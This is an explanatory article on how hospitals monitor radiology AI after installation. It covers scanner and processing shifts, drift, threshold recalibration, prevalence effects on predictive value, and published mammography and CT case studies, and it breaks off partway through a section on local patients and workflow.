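# How hospitals check radiology AI after installation for failures specific to their own patients, equipment and workflow

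## Why does a cleared radiology AI tool still need checking at each hospital?

Radiology AI tools are programs that analyse medical images and give the people reading them a result, such as a mark on a suspected lung nodule, a measurement of a blood vessel, or an alert that moves an urgent scan up the reading list. Most rely on neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a tool as a medical device, and other countries have comparable regulators. Post-deployment monitoring is the hospital's continuing check on the tool and the setting it works in, once it is in clinical use. It is meant to find failures that the regulatory studies could not have revealed because they come from one hospital's patients, equipment or working habits.

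The number of authorised tools has grown fast. The FDA's public list held 1,614 AI devices across all of medicine after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives roughly the same total. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company press release on a peer-reviewed analysis, reports that 1,094 of 1,430 records up to the end of 2025 were in radiology. IntuitionLabs counts another 135 in the first half of 2026, which brings the radiology total to roughly 1,230, though the two counts come from different versions of the list. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* includes whole MRI and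 CT scanners as well as tools that read images, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive.

These totals count the products that manufacturers may sell. GigHz cautions that authorisation records do not measure clinical adoption, so they don't show how many hospitals use each product. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of tools in use, but relies on departments to notify it.

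Clearance is also weaker evidence of performance than the word suggests. About 97% of AI devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. For radiology the share was 1%, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. A tool without such a trial may still be accurate, and manufacturers submit accuracy data that the public summaries leave out. But even an excellent trial measures performance only at the hospitals that took part. In the opinion article *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) argue that performance depends on both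 the algorithm and the institution using it.

### One examination at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B install the same version of a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. At each hospital, a breathless patient has a CT scan with an injected contrast agent, which makes the blood in the arteries look bright.

A CT scanner measures X-ray absorption from many angles, and reconstruction software turns the measurements into slices. Hospital A makes 1 mm slices with a smooth filter. Hospital B makes 3 mm slices with a sharper filter, and its technologists start the scan a few seconds earlier, when less contrast has reached the lungs. A small clot that stands out at A may blur into its surroundings at B. Radiologists adapt to such differences fairly easily, but neural networks often do not. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in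 their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes them as highly susceptible to even slight variations in image characteristics. A change in image appearance caused by the scanner, protocol or processing rather than by disease is called an acquisition shift.

The scanner saves the slices in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, whose header fields record the scanner, protocol, series name and patient details. A routing rule, usually based on these fields, determines which images go to which AI tool. Local staff often choose the series names, so a series labeled "CTPA 1 mm" at hospital A may be labeled "PE chest" at hospital B. A rule that looks for "CTPA" would then work at A but send nothing at B. A looser rule may send the wrong series, such as one taken before the contrast injection.

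Once images arrive, the AI can have a technical failure, where it produces no output, or an algorithmic failure, where it completes the run but the output is wrong or useless. An examination that the rule never sent to the AI counts as neither, and a log of AI runs will not show it because no run took place.

The model uses the same learned weights at both hospitals to compute a score from the images, say between 0 and 1. It flags an examination as positive if the score is above the operating threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and hospital B's sharper images push every score up slightly. An examination that would otherwise score 0.59 could then score 0.61 and be flagged, so the flag rate (the share of examinations that the AI marks as positive) goes up with no change in the patients. Even where the images match, one threshold may not suit both hospitals. Awais and Rehman advise hospitals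 not to treat the vendor's setting as universally optimal, because local prevalence and tolerance for false alarms differ.

Hospitals also differ in how the AI result reaches the radiologist. At hospital A, a flag moves the examination to the top of the reading list. At hospital B, the result appears as an extra image series in the PACS, the system that stores and displays medical images, and a busy radiologist may never open it. Radiologists at A look at the scan before the AI result. Those at B look at the AI result first, which raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent judgement.

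The radiologist's report is the last step in the chain. Hospitals usually also judge the AI by comparing its results with that report, because this is the easiest method. Reporting habits therefore affect how accurate the AI appears. If radiologists at hospital A report tiny clots but those at hospital B leave them out as harmless, an AI flag on such a clot counts as correct at A and as a false alarm at B.

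### How to express accuracy, and why prevalence matters

Any accuracy figure needs a reference standard, the best available answer against which to judge an AI output, such as pathology, follow-up or expert review. Four counts result from the comparison. A true positive (TP) is a flagged examination with the disease, and a false positive (FP) a flagged examination without it. A false negative (FN) is an unflagged examination with the disease, and a true negative (TN) an unflagged one without it. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

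- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased examinations that the AI flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of disease-free examinations that the AI leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of unflagged examinations that are truly free of the disease.
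- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all examinations, the share of examinations with the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity each look only at one group, the diseased or the disease-free. The predictive values mix the groups, and so they depend on prevalence as well:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals, A and B, and each hospital scans 1,000 patients. Doctors at A order the scan selectively, and 10% of those scanned have a clot. Doctors at B order it for almost anyone with chest pain, and 2% of those scanned have one.

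| Per 1,000 examinations | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| With a clot | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 90 | 98 |
| True negatives | 810 | 882 |
| Flag rate | 18% | 11.6% |
| PPV | 50% | 15.5% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Half of the alerts at Hospital A are false, compared with more than five in six at Hospital B, even though the tool works exactly as well as its manufacturer promised. Whether Hospital B should keep it depends on how much of its radiologists' time and attention those 98 false alarms take up, which no regulatory study can determine.

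### A fixed model in changing surroundings

Most cleared tools are locked, meaning their learned weights stay as they were at authorisation until the manufacturer releases a new version, so the same image gives the same score. They are locked largely because of regulation. González and colleagues explain that, until recently, a manufacturer that retrained its model on new data had to apply for approval again in both the United States and the European Union, which was slow and, for a small company, very expensive. In July 2023, only seven of 35 European certification bodies offered an audit within a year. Retraining also needs the old data, and privacy law may no longer allow the company to hold some of it. González and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

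The FDA has since loosened its rules on changing a cleared tool. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future modifications and the tests they must pass. It can then make those changes without a new approval. IntuitionLabs reports that only 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, and even a tool with a plan stays the same between releases.

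Locking makes it easier for a hospital to trace a change in the model's outputs. If the software version is the same, the likely cause is a change in the images, the patients or the connections between systems. But a locked model cannot adjust to these changes, which will happen over several years.

Drift is the general word for such a change over time, whether in the images, the patients, the AI's outputs or the relation between image and disease. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) classify drift more precisely in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. Here, X stands for the image and Y for the presence of disease.

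- Covariate shift: P(X), the distribution of images, changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the image, stays the same. A model that learned from elderly patients and now receives younger ones is their example. Acquisition shifts usually go under this heading too.
- Label shift: P(Y), the prevalence, changes, while diseased patients and healthy patients each look as they did before. An outbreak would do this.
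- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. The same image now deserves a different answer, for instance because a new guideline has redefined the disease.

A pure label shift changes the PPV but leaves sensitivity and specificity the same, as in the table above. Under a pure concept shift, neither the images nor the outputs of a locked model change, so monitoring images and flag rates will not reveal it. Detecting it requires comparing the outputs with an up-to-date reference standard. Real events usually combine different kinds of shift. For example, a hospital that opens a trauma centre with two new scanners changes its images and its prevalence at the same time.

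A model's scores can also stop matching patients' actual risk even when it still ranks patients as well as before. A score of 0.8 should correspond to disease in 80% of cases; when it no longer does, the model's calibration has drifted. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking stayed stable but the calibration got worse. Radiologists who see only a flag may not notice that the threshold for flagging now corresponds to a different level of risk.

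### A mismatch that was there from the first day

Hospital B had thick slices and low prevalence before the AI was installed, so these require a different kind of check from drift, which happens over time.

A mismatch between sites and drift over time look alike statistically. Guan and colleagues express both as a comparison of two distributions, with an alarm when some measure of the distance between them exceeds a limit: δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε. The two problems differ in the reference data (P_ref), which comes from elsewhere when checking for a mismatch and usually from an earlier period at the same site when checking for drift.

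A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that mark more variation than chance would normally give. Hospitals commonly set the centre line from a start-up period. If a tool had 92% sensitivity in its regulatory study but has 78% at hospital B from the first day, the start-up months put the centre line at 78%. Every later month then falls near 78%, and the chart gives no alarm for years while the tool misses more than one clot in five, because the chart detects only changes since installation. At one breast-screening site, the AI's recall rate tripled after a mammography software upgrade. If the site had installed the AI after the upgrade, a control chart would have missed that problem too.

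To find such a gap, a hospital needs a benchmark from outside its own start-up period. It can test the tool on local examinations with a trusted reference standard and compare the results with the manufacturer's figures. Ideally, it does this in shadow mode, which means running the AI on live examinations while hiding its results from clinicians. The tool may score lower at a hospital whose patients are sicker or have smaller clots, even without a technical fault, but the results still show how well it works there.

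### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and surveillance

Terms for these checks are used inconsistently, but *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives the clearest definitions. Evaluation takes place before or at deployment and confirms that the tool performs as expected. An audit is a structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard. Monitoring, in the narrow sense, is the continuous or routine observation of indicators such as flag rate and turnaround time, to detect change. "Post-deployment monitoring" covers both audits and routine observation. Evaluation is well suited to catching a mismatch present from the first day, and monitoring to noticing drift between audits. An audit can find either problem, but staff time limits how often audits are done.

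Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor the safety and performance of its device after sale. The College separates this duty from the hospital's work, but it uses the title "post-market surveillance audit" for a sample audit that a hospital department would carry out. Readers will find the term used for hospital work elsewhere too.

Manufacturers and hospitals each have information that the other lacks. A manufacturer can compare many hospitals and spot a fault that appears at all of them, but it depends on customers to report errors. It also often does not know patients' ethnicity or other details, which privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sharing. A hospital has its own radiology reports, pathology results and scanner maintenance records, but not those of other hospitals. A fault that affects one site in fifty could easily go unnoticed in the manufacturer's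 average results.

The College likens monitoring to the MOT, Britain's periodic roadworthiness test for cars. Radiology departments' own quality control of scanners is a closer model. At regular intervals, a technologist or physicist scans a phantom, a test object with known contents, and compares the measurements with fixed tolerances. The division of labour is also similar, with the manufacturer responsible for the product and the hospital for testing the unit in its own building. AI monitoring can borrow the fixed schedule, a named person responsible, limits agreed in advance, and a fresh test after every upgrade.

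Hospitals can test a scanner by imaging a phantom, an object with known properties, but radiology AI has no full equivalent. A hospital could run a hundred old scans with known diagnoses through the AI every month, but a locked model, which doesn't change with use, would return the same answers each time. This test would catch an unannounced software change or a corrupted installation, but not a new reconstruction filter, a broken routing rule or a shift in referrals, because the stored scans bypass all of them. Sending a phantom through the whole chain would test the connections, but not whether the AI can detect disease, because a phantom has none.

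So the AI has to be tested on real patients, and nobody knows the right answers for them in advance. Awais and Rehman describe the same limit in their comparison with the antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. They note that laboratories measure bacterial resistance by standard methods, whereas the clinical labels for judging an AI may be imperfect, delayed, subjective or inconsistently recorded. A physicist gets the result of a phantom test the same morning, but proof that the AI missed a small lung cancer may take a year to arrive, and may never reach the hospital if the patient moves away.

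## How do scanners, image processing and software versions change what the AI reports?

An AI tool works on pixel values, which depend on the hospital's equipment as well as on the patient. *Causality matters in medical imaging*, a paper on why medical image data differ between sites, lists several kinds of mismatch, including acquisition shift, in which the pixels change but the disease and the labels do not. In a manifestation shift, the same disease affects the anatomy differently. In an annotation shift, doctors label the same image differently.

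### From the detector to the pixel

Equipment can alter the pixels at several points. Detectors, which turn X-rays into an electrical signal, differ in pixel size, the noise they add, and how strongly they respond to X-rays of different energies. Photon-counting CT, in which the detector registers X-ray photons one at a time, differs enough to have caused AI failures at the Mayo Clinic. A lower dose also makes the image noisier because it uses fewer X-rays.

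In CT, the reconstruction filter, or kernel, also influences what the AI reports. A sharp kernel preserves edges but amplifies noise, and a smooth one does the reverse. The choice of kernel therefore changes how lung texture and the border of a nodule appear, and a neural network may have learned to rely on both.

Slice thickness has a simpler effect. Thicker slices can average a small nodule with the lung around it, reducing its contrast, which radiologists call the partial volume effect. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1,000 and water at 0. Suppose a solid nodule is 4 mm across and measures about 40 HU, in lung tissue at about −850 HU. In a 1 mm slice through its middle, the nodule stands out from the lung by 890 HU. If the slices are 5 mm thick and the boundary between two of them cuts the nodule in half, each slice contains 2 mm of nodule and 3 mm of lung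 at the nodule's centre, which average to −494 HU. The contrast drops to 356 HU, or 40% of what it was.

X-ray and mammography systems also process the image after capture. The detector's raw image has too little contrast for people to read comfortably, so the manufacturer's software applies a tone curve, which converts each raw brightness into a displayed one, and usually sharpens edges and raises local contrast. Manufacturers process images differently and may change their processing in an upgrade. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) treats the difference between vendors as one tone curve for the whole image. A correcting network with only seven convolution layers had more capacity than the task needed and began to overfit. That suggests some acquisition shifts are simple to undo, but the experiment involved no enhancement other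 than the tone curve, and real processing often includes others.

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compares 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. A change of scanner lowered performance in 11 of them, and the size of the drop depended on the type of imaging. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 screening examinations, 324 of them followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, and the 11 best models from an open competition. Settings such as tube voltage, exposure and compression force were associated with differences of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity.

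AI and radiologists were vulnerable to different settings. The combined AI models' specificity fell by 4.5% for each standard-deviation rise in exposure, while the radiologists' specificity did not change detectably. With stronger compression, the radiologists had a small loss and the AI had none. These models came from a competition, so the effects may differ in size for cleared products. But a hospital can't count on its radiologists to notice an image change that harms the AI, because the images may look fine to them.

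### What a fixed threshold does with shifted scores

A change in the pixels can alter the order of the AI's scores or shift them all up or down. The usual way to tell these effects apart is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen examination with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

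Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The tool's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for healthy women and 2.5 for women with cancer. The tool flags any score above 1.5.

| Situation | Threshold | Cancers flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1.5 | 84 | 661 | 0.96 |
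| All scores rise by 0.5 | 1.5 | 93 | 1,571 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a new threshold | 2.0 | 84 | 661 | 0.96 |
| Only the cancers' scores fall, by 1.0 | 1.5 | 50 | 661 | 0.86 |
| The same, after a new threshold | 0.5 | 84 | 3,055 | 0.86 |

In the second row, the ranking is unchanged, but the flag rate has more than doubled, from 7.5% to 16.6%. Moving the threshold by the same 0.5 fully corrects this. In the fourth row, the tool has lost some of its ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Lowering the threshold detects the missed cancers again but produces more than four times as many false alarms as before.

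Of the two problems, only the one that is easy to repair is also easy to see. In the fourth row, the tool misses half the cancers, but its flag rate is 7.1%, which nobody would distinguish from 7.5% in a normal month.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warned that new scanner hardware or processing software can change clinically relevant measures even when a model's AUC stays stable. Most real examples since then have come from breast screening, probably because screening programmes perform many similar examinations and keep good records of later cancers.

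### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The best-documented upgrade problem comes from NHS Grampian's breast-screening service in north-east Scotland. Kheiron Medical Technologies ran its commercial AI tool, Mia, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, without access to the clinical outcomes. Researchers in Aberdeen then evaluated Mia's performance and published the results in 2023. The work was retrospective, so the AI did not affect any woman's care. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recalling a woman for more tests was 0.1117.

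At that setting Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service itself had recalled. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for the site. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, which made Grampian's machines, but had not evaluated it on their model, the Selenia Dimensions.

Kheiron then calculated a site-specific threshold of 0.2938 from a sample of Grampian's own examinations, which revealed a second problem. When the researchers plotted the recall rate by month, it jumped at four of the five mammography machines, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The AI software had not changed, but monthly recall rates roughly tripled, from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade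 to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it.

This is strong evidence because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the patients or referral policy is unlikely to have reached each machine on the day of its own upgrade. The first human readers performed similarly before and after the upgrade, with a sensitivity of 85.4% before and 87.9% after, and a specificity of 95.1% before and 95.6% after.

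The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On 45,444 examinations not used for calibration, these thresholds cut the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, or about 16,000 fewer recalls. Sensitivity for cancers found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, so Mia would have flagged 277 of 303 cancers instead of 298, still more than the 261 that the first reader found.

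The Royal College of Radiologists describes the case slightly inaccurately in its guidance. It says the recall rate tripled to nearly 50% after the upgrade, then met clinical expectations once the threshold was changed. But the figure near 50% was the rate at the manufacturer's preset threshold over the whole three years, with the software versions combined. After the threshold changed, the rate was still 13.0%, more than double the first reader's 5.4% and above the 9% that British screening standards accept for double reading. The distinction matters in practice because Grampian had two faults, one present from the first day and one that began with the upgrade, and a single new threshold for the site fixed only the first.

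### A threshold from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

The Aberdeen researchers used old data, whereas *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test during live screening, with thresholds carefully set in advance. The team first tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, where it found more cancers than the first human reader at a similar specificity. They then ran it in shadow mode at 12 sites belonging to two London services, on 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024.

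The team chose a separate threshold for each service using that service's own images, but those images dated from around 2016. The team had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After about two weeks of live running, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%.

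They noticed the problem by comparing the AI's recall rate with the human readers' rate on the same women. The recall rate was a stand-in for follow-up results, which were not yet available, so nobody had evidence that the AI was wrong about any particular woman. The whole prospective phase contained only 73 cancers, so two weeks of data could not have shown much about sensitivity.

The team then raised the thresholds. Over the next four weeks or so, the AI's recall rate was 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both. Only the first service was now within the target. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week for both AI and humans, so some of the improvement may be chance.

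Kelly and colleagues name several overlapping changes between 2016 and 2023. The services had brought in newer mammography machines, and the mix of patients varied. Human readers had also become more specific, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI even though the AI had not changed. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the AI ranked cases as well as before.

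The stored data gave a rough measure of the machine's effect. Among images from Hologic equipment, the AI's recall rate was 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The two machines scanned different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference. But Grampian also used the Selenia Dimensions, and Kheiron had previously calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia. Two unrelated AI products therefore recalled too many women on the same newer model. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the problem lies in the images rather than in a quirk of either network.

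### One AI on three makes of machine

A screening programme with several makes of machine can have such a mismatch from the start, without any upgrade. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023 at six sites of a Swiss screening programme. A commercial tool, ProFound AI version 3.1, gave each examination a score from 0 to 100. The data included 115 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that radiologists had judged unsuspicious.

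They first used the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) to find the best single threshold for all machines, which was 23. They then repeated the calculation for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
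| Flag rate at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| The machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flag rate at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity of double reading without AI | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Scores on the Philips machine were too low, the opposite of the shift in Scotland, so the danger was missed cancers rather than false alarms. The difference remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other patient factors. At the shared threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with two on each of the other machines. A manager who looked only at flag rates might have thought the AI worked best at the Philips site.

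Separate thresholds cut the overall flag rate from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught some of the cancers the AI had missed on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues still consider its performance on that machine poor, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some devices. They suspect the training data is the cause. According to an executive of iCAD, the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, although the company had licensed the tool for all three machines in the programme.

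Blum and colleagues' conclusion about the Philips machine is plausible, but it rests on 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for its recalibrated sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, 87.7% on Siemens and 86.8% on GE, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The Youden index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so a programme more concerned about missed cancers could choose a threshold below 16. There were too few cancers to test the thresholds on separate data, so all the recalibrated figures are probably somewhat too high. The best reason to suspect that the AI is really worse at distinguishing cancers on Philips images is that radiologists did well on the same images, so the signs of cancer were visible.

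Even with separate thresholds for the two machines, radiologists could misread the scores if they see them alongside the flags. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but unremarkable on the Siemens machine, where a quarter of all examinations score above 21. Radiologists who read images from both could dismiss a cancer on a Philips image because its score looks low. Neither the programme nor its radiologists initially knew that the scores differed between machines.

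*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a 2023 study of 275,900 mammograms, simulated a service in which AI replaced one of two human readers. The results were at least non-inferior to ordinary double reading for every equipment vendor and site. At one site the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8%, with almost no change in cancer detection. But these results measure the AI and the people around it together. A human reader and an arbitration step can correct many of the AI's errors, though this creates extra arbitration work. The AI's own scores may therefore still have differed between machines.

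### Slice thickness and lung nodules

The evidence for CT is more limited. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a test that a hospital could run without special access to its scanner. The hospital would use software to degrade ordinary scans with known nodules in ways that imitate other scanner settings, then count how many nodules the AI still detects. Soliman tried this with an openly available detection network on 21 scans from the public LIDC-IDRI collection. The scans contained 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

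On the original scans, the network found 57 nodules, a sensitivity of 45.2%. Adding random noise to imitate a lower radiation dose reduced this only to 42.1% with milder noise and 41.3% with harsher noise. Averaging neighbouring slices to imitate 3 mm slices also gave 41.3%. Imitating 5 mm slices reduced sensitivity to 26.2%, or 33 nodules, and it was lower than in all the other conditions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

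This pattern is consistent with the physics, since random noise raises pixel values as often as it lowers them and leaves the nodule's shape in place, while thick slices blend the nodule into the lung. The size of the effect is less certain because this was a small pilot by one author and it does not report false alarms, which are needed to measure how far discrimination fell. The abstract and the methods also define the dose conditions differently, one as reductions of 25% and 50% and the other as 25% and 50% of the original dose.

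The low baseline detection rate is also odd. Soliman describes the test scans as external, but they come from LIDC-IDRI, and the network's training set, LUNA16, is a selection from the same collection. The network found fewer than half the nodules even in scans from a familiar source, so it may have been set up incorrectly. In one scan it detected none of ten nodules under any condition, and in another its confident detections were in the wrong places. The test's design is sensible for a hospital to copy, but its results should not yet guide the choice of slice thickness.

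### When the AI itself changes

A new version of the AI can change the results even when the scanners stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so any difference was due to the software. Transpara gives a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

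Version 2.1 was better overall than version 1.7. The AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the share of those cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. But 11 of the 737 cancers dropped from 10 to a lower score, including three that both radiologists had rated as at least moderately suspicious. Of the 3,071 women radiologists had recalled and found to be free of cancer, 963 scored 10 with version 2.1, up from 774 with version 1.7. If radiologists give weight to the score, the new version could lead to more unnecessary recalls, though Larsen and colleagues could not measure that from old data.

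Almost a quarter of the 200 women with interval cancers would have had a different result with the new version, because 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the number scoring 10 only went from 90 to 89. The share of all examinations with a score of 10 also barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%. A hospital that watched only its flag rate would probably have missed the update.

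Updates also make a product's published evidence less applicable to the version in use. MASAI, a randomised trial in Malmö, reported 29% more screen-detected cancers with Transpara version 1.7 than with standard double reading. Version 2.1, available for clinical use since December 2024, may well do better, but the trial did not test it.

Measurement tools raise a further problem because doctors compare measurements over time. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an internal audit in which staff compared the old and updated versions of a tool on the same chest CT scans. The tool counts lung nodules and measures their volume. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. The College gives no published source for the audit and does not name the product, give the number of scans or say which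 version was more accurate. The percentages are better read as an example of what can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

A software update could make a stable nodule appear to have grown if the old version measured last year's scan and the new version measures this year's. Volume grows with the cube of diameter, so a new version that draws the nodule's outline 10% wider reports a volume 33% larger. Running last year's scan through the new version as well would remove the false growth.

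### When is a new threshold enough?

A new threshold is enough when the AI still ranks patients correctly on the new images and its scores have only shifted up or down overall. London fits this best, with an AUC of 0.98 before and after. Aberdeen fits fairly well, though its overall AUC of 0.95 mixes images from both software versions. On the Swiss Philips machine, a new threshold helped but may not have been enough. With Soliman's 5 mm slices, no threshold restored the sensitivity that thinner slices gave at the same threshold, and a much lower threshold might have caused many false alarms.

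Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate drift, but expect substantial changes in how a hospital acquires its images to require retraining. They did not test how large a change makes retraining necessary, and nobody else seems to have established this either.

Adjusting for known differences between patients does not make up for poor images. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper on a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children, reports that performance fell steeply when the team first ran the model on new patients in shadow mode. The team suspected a younger population, a different balance of left and right kidneys, and a change in image processing. They rebuilt the model to take age and side into account, but the AUC improved only slightly.

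Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to recalibrate automatically, without diagnoses. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, adjusts scores from the new scanner to match the distribution of scores from the old one. This suits a hospital that can't wait years for outcomes. But the method preserves the order of the scores, so if the AI has become worse at separating patients with disease from those without it, alignment cannot restore that ability. And if scores rose because more patients were ill, a simple alignment would treat the real increase as a scanner effect and remove it.

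A hospital needs confirmed cases to check whether the AI still distinguishes patients with disease from those without it, and these accumulate slowly in screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in a subgroup of women takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The same numbers apply to a single machine, so a site that screens 5,000 women a year would need two to three years, by which time it may have upgraded the machine again. The wait is shorter where disease is more common. If one in ten CT scans for pulmonary embolism is positive, 1,500 scans will include 150 positive cases.

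When only the reconstruction or processing has changed, a hospital that has kept the raw data can test the AI more quickly by producing both versions of each patient's images and running the AI on each. Because both versions come from the same patients, differences in scores cannot come from a change in the patients. Old examinations with known diagnoses are sufficient for this test. This isn't practical for a new detector, because few patients have the same scan on both the old and new machines.

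## How do local patients and workflow produce failures that a scanner check would miss?

A hospital can run the same patients' scans through its old and new image processing, get matching scores from the AI, and still have a tool that works badly for its patients. Because this test uses the same patients throughout and sends their images directly to the AI, it doesn't check how the hospital's mix of patients affects the AI's performance, or whether the right images reach the AI in time for anyone to use the result.

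### One tool, two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, 15% of whom have one. The hospital then also starts using it on routine follow-up scans of cancer patients, 2% of whom have an embolism that nobody suspected. Assume the images are equally good in both groups.

| Per 10,000 examinations | Suspected clot | Cancer follow-up |
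|---|---|---|
| With a clot | 1,500 | 200 |
| True positives | 1,350 | 180 |
| False positives | 425 | 490 |
| Flag rate | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 76% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 94.9% |

Nearly three in four alerts on the follow-up scans are false, but the other figures look reassuring. The flag rate is less than half the rate in the emergency patients, and overall accuracy (the share of all examinations the AI classifies correctly) is slightly higher.

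Overall accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare, because it mostly reflects results in healthy patients. At 2% prevalence, a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, which is what "accuracy paradox" usually means. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (2024), an early test of chest X-ray AI in primary care, reported a milder example, with 95% accuracy and 98% specificity but only 48% sensitivity.

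*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a related problem, in which radiologists think an accurate tool is inaccurate because most of its alerts are false. The tool in the study looks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a main brain artery that can cause a severe stroke. One tertiary hospital ran it in the emergency department from 1 to 27 September 2021, and the researchers later checked its results for the 48 patients who had CT angiograms, scans of the contrast-filled arteries. The tool found both patients who had an occlusion, and its specificity was 92%, but its positive predictive value was 33%, so about four of its six alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported 95–98%. The hospital stopped using the tool.

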